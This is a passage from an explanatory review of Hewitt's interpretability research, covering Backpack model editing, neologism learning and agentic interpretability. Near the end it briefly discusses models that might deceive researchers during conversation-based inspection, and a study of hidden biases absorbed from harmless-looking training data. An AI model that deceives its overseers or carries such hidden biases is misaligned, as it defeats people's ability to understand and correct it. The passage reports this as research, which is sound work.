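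They compared sense finetuning with two ordinary kinds of finetuning, or further training: full finetuning, which can change every parameter, and LoRA, which learns a small correction to selected parts of the network. On the Backpack at the strictest cap, sense finetuning raised the average success rate by 4.8 percentage points, against 0.3 for full finetuning and 0.1 for LoRA. At the looser caps, it also had more unintended effects on related text, a natural risk when an adjustment works the same way everywhere.

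### Using a small model to repair a large one

Most models have no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues tried to transfer the repairs to GPT-J, an ordinary Transformer about 35 times larger than the Backpack. They edited the Backpack, measured how its predictions had changed, and added the change to GPT-J's:

log p_new = log p_GPT-J + β (log p_edited − log p_original) + constant

With β = 1, if the edit doubles the Backpack's probability of "Yaren", it also doubles GPT-J's, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. GPT-J itself stays the same. The table gives the average gain in success rate, in percentage points, over a baseline of 40.2%.

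| Permitted rise in loss | Full finetuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J with edited Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Backpack performs best only under the strictest cap on the rise in loss. Hewitt and colleagues consider the stricter caps arguably the most important, because the aim is to change the model as little as possible. Someone who could accept a 0.1% rise in loss would do better to finetune GPT-J directly.

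Even at the strictest cap, more than half of the Backpack's lead over LoRA comes from the grammar of rare verbs, where the Backpack gained 11.9 points and LoRA 2.0. The Backpack gained nothing on recent changes in the world. The researchers also tried only ten random training settings for each method on GPT-J, compared with 25 for sense finetuning. They had found every method very sensitive to these settings, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

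### When plain training works as well as insight

The result on Pythia, a family of ordinary Transformers, was more awkward for Hewitt. The comparison there included MEMIT, a leading editing method that builds on research into where Transformers store facts. When loss was allowed to rise by 0.01%, LoRA did better on average than MEMIT, even though LoRA wasn't designed for precise repairs.

This result casts doubt on the idea that understanding a model gives us control over it. If Hewitt's repair standard is right, and a method based on knowledge of a model's insides does worse than one that ignores them, then that knowledge has not yet helped much. Hewitt compares the result to his oracle, in that we learn that finetuning works but not why, and he calls this unsatisfying but effective.

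MEMIT normally requires someone to mark the subject of each fact, but the main test gave it only plain text. When Hewitt and colleagues marked the subjects, its gain on the largest Pythia model rose from 2.7 to 21.0 points for capitals and from 1.7 to 21.8 for chief executives. It still did almost nothing for stereotypes or verb grammar. So the insight behind MEMIT did help with facts, the kind of problem it was about, provided that a person first marked the subjects. Hewitt and colleagues preferred the plain-text test because they expected it to apply more widely in practice.

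### Hewitt's verdict and what followed

The Backpack paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and Hewitt gave eight talks on it between April and August 2023, including at Anthropic and Apple. But in the conclusion of his August 2024 dissertation, he wrote that the control the Backpack offered was "simply too low-level" to interest the wider community enough, and that he did not expect the Backpack to become popular.

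The examples support Hewitt's view. A sense vector can weaken the link between "nurse" and "she", but it's hard to see which word's vectors an engineer would adjust to stop a chatbot from urging a journalist to leave his spouse. Hewitt still valued one lesson from the project, that more capable models can learn better "hooks" for people to use. He hoped researchers would keep forming intuitions about models and then check those intuitions by controlling or improving existing models.

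Later surveys treat the Backpack as one of several attempts at interpretability by design. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an active area, but note that many attempts to make a model's internal activity interpretable have reduced performance too much. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) likewise finds that such models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, repeat the concern that sums of fixed vectors may miss some of how senses interact, and add that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

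*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 report from the company Guide Labs, describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 47 times as many parameters as the largest Backpack. As in a Backpack, each word's score is a sum of contributions, so an engineer can amplify or suppress one of them. But most of the contributions come from concepts rather than individual words, which partly answers Hewitt's complaint about low-level control. The developers chose names for more than 33,000 of the concepts before training, the approach Hewitt had argued against. The model also learns unnamed concepts to cover what the list leaves out.

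Madsen and colleagues found that the concepts reduced performance by a small, fixed amount, even as they increased the computing power for training a thousandfold. This is evidence against Hewitt's prediction that concepts chosen in advance would hold a model back, at least by much. The finished model, Steerling, still trails most of its peers. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size, although those had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after Steerling was trained to follow instructions, when it scored 33.6% on a different set of tests, against 45.4% for five peers. Most of the peers date from 2023 and 2024, so Steerling is far behind the best models of 2026.

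Steerling's named controls are also limited to concepts that people already have words for, and by 2025 Hewitt was arguing that existing words would not be enough.

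## New words for talking with models about their concepts

In their position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and language models need new shared words, or neologisms. They wrote the paper at Google DeepMind.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and his coauthors assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, a premise they illustrate but don't try to prove. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts with its 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo may have recognized a pattern on the board that no person had thought of, and nobody has yet worked out what it was. In a better-documented case from chess, researchers extracted concepts unknown to human players from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so a machine's concept can be foreign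 to people and still learnable.

Hewitt and colleagues expect a close look to reveal differences even in concepts that people and a model seem to share, such as positive sentiment or high-quality code. Understanding a model is then a communication problem. People have to convey their own concepts to the model to control it, and learn the model's concepts to understand it.

Familiar words can make us think we already know what we have found. OpenAI researchers discovered a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept sentiment_M, where M stands for machine, to remind us that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has yet described. They also ask why safety teams at leading companies would not be using models' high-level concepts of safety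 if researchers had already found them.

Words are also a guide to how much detail to aim for. Nobody has a word for the exact placement of chairs around a table, because it would rarely be useful, and few words are as general as "thing". A successful new word like "doomscroll" is specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. By this standard, a complete account of a network's circuits is too detailed, and testing only its outputs is too coarse. Words can also be combined with other words. Someone who learns that a model's idea of a good answer differs from theirs only in length can ask for a good_M answer and add "but make it short".

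### Four objections

Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary English may be able to describe any of a model's concepts, given enough words. They argue for new words because without the word "house" we would have to describe one every time, and we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that we can't understand AI without them.

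Hewitt and colleagues think that superhuman systems will again widen the gap between people and machines, and that it only seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people at tasks such as writing poetry and code. They therefore disagree with the view that the problem will disappear as models grow. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change the response, for reasons nobody can explain.

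The remaining objections come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks part by part. Some researchers hope for an exhaustive map of a model's circuits, and some regard any abstraction as a loss. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map is feasible for large models. They add that biologists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. Every explanation also uses some abstraction, since nobody wants an account of the atoms in the chip.

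### Teaching a model one word

The paper's method, neologism learning, works as follows:

1. Add one new word to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting vector, such as a copy of the vector for "ensure".
2. Freeze the rest of the model.
3. Write instructions that contain the new word. Pair each with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that does not.
4. Adjust the new word's vector until the model favours the chosen responses.
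5. Use the word in prompts like any other.

Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

To state the training objective, let r(y) be the logarithm of how many times more likely response y has become since training began:

r(y) = log [ p_now(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ]

With y_c as the chosen response, y_r as the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), training minimizes the average of

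L = −log σ(β [r(y_c) − r(y_r)]) − log σ(β r(y_c))

The constant β is 0.2. Before training, both values of r are 0, so L = 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 (rounded). If the chosen response becomes 148 times as likely (r = 5) and the rejected one stays the same, each term drops to 0.31. The first term alone could also fall if both responses became less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further. This happened in early experiments, and the model's text broke down, so the researchers added the second term. (The published formula adds the starting model's log-ratio in the first term, but the paper's own description requires subtracting it, as here.)

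Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2B, a small open model, asking for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma's responses never fell within either range when the prompt began with the ordinary word "Ensure", but they often did when the new word replaced it. In one example, a tiramisu recipe went from 344 words too short to within the limits, partly through padding such as a warning that the coffee base won't set without enough espresso.

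To create a word for diversity, they had a stronger model write a series of different responses to the same instruction, then trained the word to favour each response over the one before. They tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries it had only about a 20% chance of guessing a given target number. Random guessing has a 69% chance after 10 tries. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

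Unlike those two words, which convey human concepts to the model, a third, good_M, was meant to convey to people the model's concept of a good response. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers used the highest-scoring responses as the chosen examples in training and the lowest-scoring as the rejected ones. When they then asked for "extremely good_M" responses, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M" ones. The difference is modest, but the training had never paired the word with "not". When asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and the responses it had scored lowest were often refusals.

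### More concepts, and combinations

The fuller test came in October 2025. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts on the newer Gemma-3-4B. A stronger model wrote the training responses from plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". The score is the share of the gap between ordinary behaviour and the training examples that a word closes:

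(score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

Ordinary Gemma averaged 787 words per response, and the training examples for short text averaged 90. The new word scored 105%, or about 55 words per response. The average score over the seven concepts was 92%, and only the word for long text scored badly, at 36%. Five more complicated concepts, such as references to islands and other places, also worked well.

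A person might instead explain a new word by giving examples in the prompt. With ten examples, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on five of the concepts, compared with 101% for the trained words. But the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96% with ten examples. The advantage of neologism learning on simple concepts may therefore be largely limited to small models.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained three new words together, one each for responses that are short, that contain more numbers, and to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference response. The last property is hard to describe in words, but its new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. When the researchers requested all three properties, the harmonic mean of the three success rates was 0.48 for the new words and 0.39 for examples. Examples did better for short responses alone,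 by 92% to 74%. The harmonic mean doesn't measure how often a single response had all three properties, and the training data already included combinations.

### The story of "lack"

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers and prompted Gemma-3-4B for ten synonyms. The reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its synonyms included "no", "absence" and "lack". In his blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that they first took this for a negative result because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise".

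Then they tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the length of the training examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no access to the new word, but when they asked it for "lack" answers, its median response length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu ended, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt notes that asking Gemma for a single sentence does not produce this terse tone, so in this respect "lack" describes the new word better than a request for a single sentence does.

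The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that looks wrong to people but has a similar effect on models. They call a model's own account of a new word self-verbalization. They check this account with plug-in evaluation, which involves putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and comparing the model's behaviour.

They also collected longer descriptions by asking Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what kind of responses it stands for. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the answers into one instruction. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each method closed.

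| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short text | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

### What a successful description proves

Plug-in evaluation shows that a description has a causal effect. For example, putting "lack" in a prompt makes responses shorter. This is a much better check than asking whether a description sounds plausible, which would have ruled out "lack".

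But a description can pass without being accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers has the highest score in the table, 127%. The training examples for that word came from a stronger model instructed to give factually wrong or flawed answers, but the description is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and avoid complete sentences. It scores high because gibberish counts as a wrong answer, even though the trainers hadn't asked for gibberish.

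The starting vector also seems to influence the synonyms. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short text began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Yet asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short text. Hewitt and Liang addressed a similar problem in probes by measuring how well a probe does on random labels. The paper doesn't include the equivalent test, which would measure how much randomly chosen words shorten Gemma's answers.

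Hewitt and colleagues point out another weakness of the long descriptions. Gemma often displayed the behaviour while answering the questions, for instance by using "like" in every sentence, so Gemini could describe what it saw in the transcript and ignore Gemma's explanation. Even a perfect score would show only that the word and the description lead to similar behaviour, since two prompts can shorten an answer through different processes inside the model. In the blog post, Hewitt says researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned, and asks whether models do worse on concepts less tied to particular words.

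### Is it more than a soft prompt?

Neologism learning closely resembles two older methods, soft prompts and steering vectors. A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors that a researcher adds to a frozen model's input, and a steering vector is added to the model's internal vectors as it runs. In the blog post, Hewitt describes neologism learning as either finetuning or steering and says "they're really the same family of things". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the way people use the vector to be new. People can put the word anywhere in a sentence, negate it, combine it with other words and ask the model about it.

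Negating a learned word works fairly well. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two words on Mistral 7B, one for short answers and one, "~kidmode", for answers suited to schoolchildren. Answers were more technical with "not ~kidmode" than with "~kidmode", and most technical with "anti-~kidmode".

New words can be combined, but they are less reliable together than alone. The child-friendly word closed 69.2% of the gap by itself but only 23.4% when Park and colleagues used both words. *Neologism Learning* reports a similar weakness. Requests for two concepts together scored 52% after training on only one form of request and 76% after training on more varied requests. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained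 comparable vectors for requirements such as "answer in French" or "use 10 to 50 words". They found that combining these vectors well required training another vector that acts as an "and". With it, the vectors outperformed written instructions, even on combinations absent from the training.

Self-verbalization is not limited to words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts of one to three vectors for recognizing objects in specialized images, such as medical scans. With the soft prompt in place, the researchers had the model describe the objects it was detecting, then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. The instruction matched the best automatic method for finding written prompts, which scored 12.5 on detection accuracy. The soft prompts scored 14.2, so the instruction appears not to capture everything in them.

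It is also unclear how often new words do better than existing ones. Instead of using a new word, Park and colleagues tried giving Mistral the instruction that had produced their training data. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% compared with 69.2% for the new word. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word for "hallucinations", meaning made-up answers, on 20 paragraphs defining the term. Telling Llama 3.1 8B not to hallucinate reduced made-up answers from 28.7% to 21.9% with the new word, and to 19.1% with the ordinary English word. Both versions worked mainly by making the model decline more questions, including some it would have got right. However, in a second experiment, on language teaching, they found that the new word interfered less with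 other instructions than a prompt full of definitions did.

These comparisons are not quite fair to the proposal, because they use concepts that English already has words for. English also has words for all seven simple concepts in *Neologism Learning*, whose training data came from English instructions. The word for responses to which Gemini assigns high probability is closer to what Hewitt has in mind, and it clearly worked better than examples. But the published descriptions cover only the seven simple concepts, so we don't know whether Gemma could have explained that word to a person.

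### Letting the model do the teaching

Neither neologism paper tests whether people can learn the meaning of a new word. The experiment with grandmasters shows that people can learn some machine concepts, but the participants were experts studying chess, and it did not use neologism learning.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should actively help people understand them. In agentic interpretability, a model converses with a person, tracks what the person knows and adapts its explanations accordingly. In one imagined example, a chess tutor finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles about it and answers the player's questions.

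In another example, researchers talk to a model while switching off some of its internal connections, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers see inside it. Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

Kim and colleagues admit that the approach gives up completeness, since a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to mislead. For high-stakes safety work, they therefore recommend methods that inspect the model directly. In June 2025, they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted to use this period to catch up. Evaluation is also difficult because each person's replies shape the conversation, so no two are the same. They suggest using language models in place of people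 during early development, but accept that the final test must involve people.

Kim and colleagues also state that models "do not know why they behave as they do". A model may handle long documents badly without being able to report it, much as native speakers use grammatical rules that they cannot explain. Kim and colleagues hope that a person's questions can help both the person and the model work out why the model behaves as it does. The same limitation applies equally to self-verbalization, which is a good reason to treat a model's account of a new word as a hypothesis to test.

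They do propose a test of human understanding. A person talks with the model, then predicts how it will apply a concept to new cases, such as whether it will rate a particular response as good. The researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual ratings. For a word like good_M, the test would show whether the person had learned its meaning.

### Hewitt's stated aims in 2026

The INTERPLAY workshop's *Schedule* for 10 October 2025 lists a talk by Hewitt titled "Interplay research is alignment research with a big bet". On his home page, Hewitt adds "interpretability" in brackets after "Interplay".

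His home page in 2026 describes a small lab at Columbia focused on interpretability, safety, reasoning and generalization. He wants to understand both models' internal mechanisms and their "often-surprising generalization behaviors". In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) study one such behavior, in which a model picks up a hidden bias from training data that looks harmless. He and Melody Ma have also written about how reasoning models can better use the knowledge stored in their parameters.
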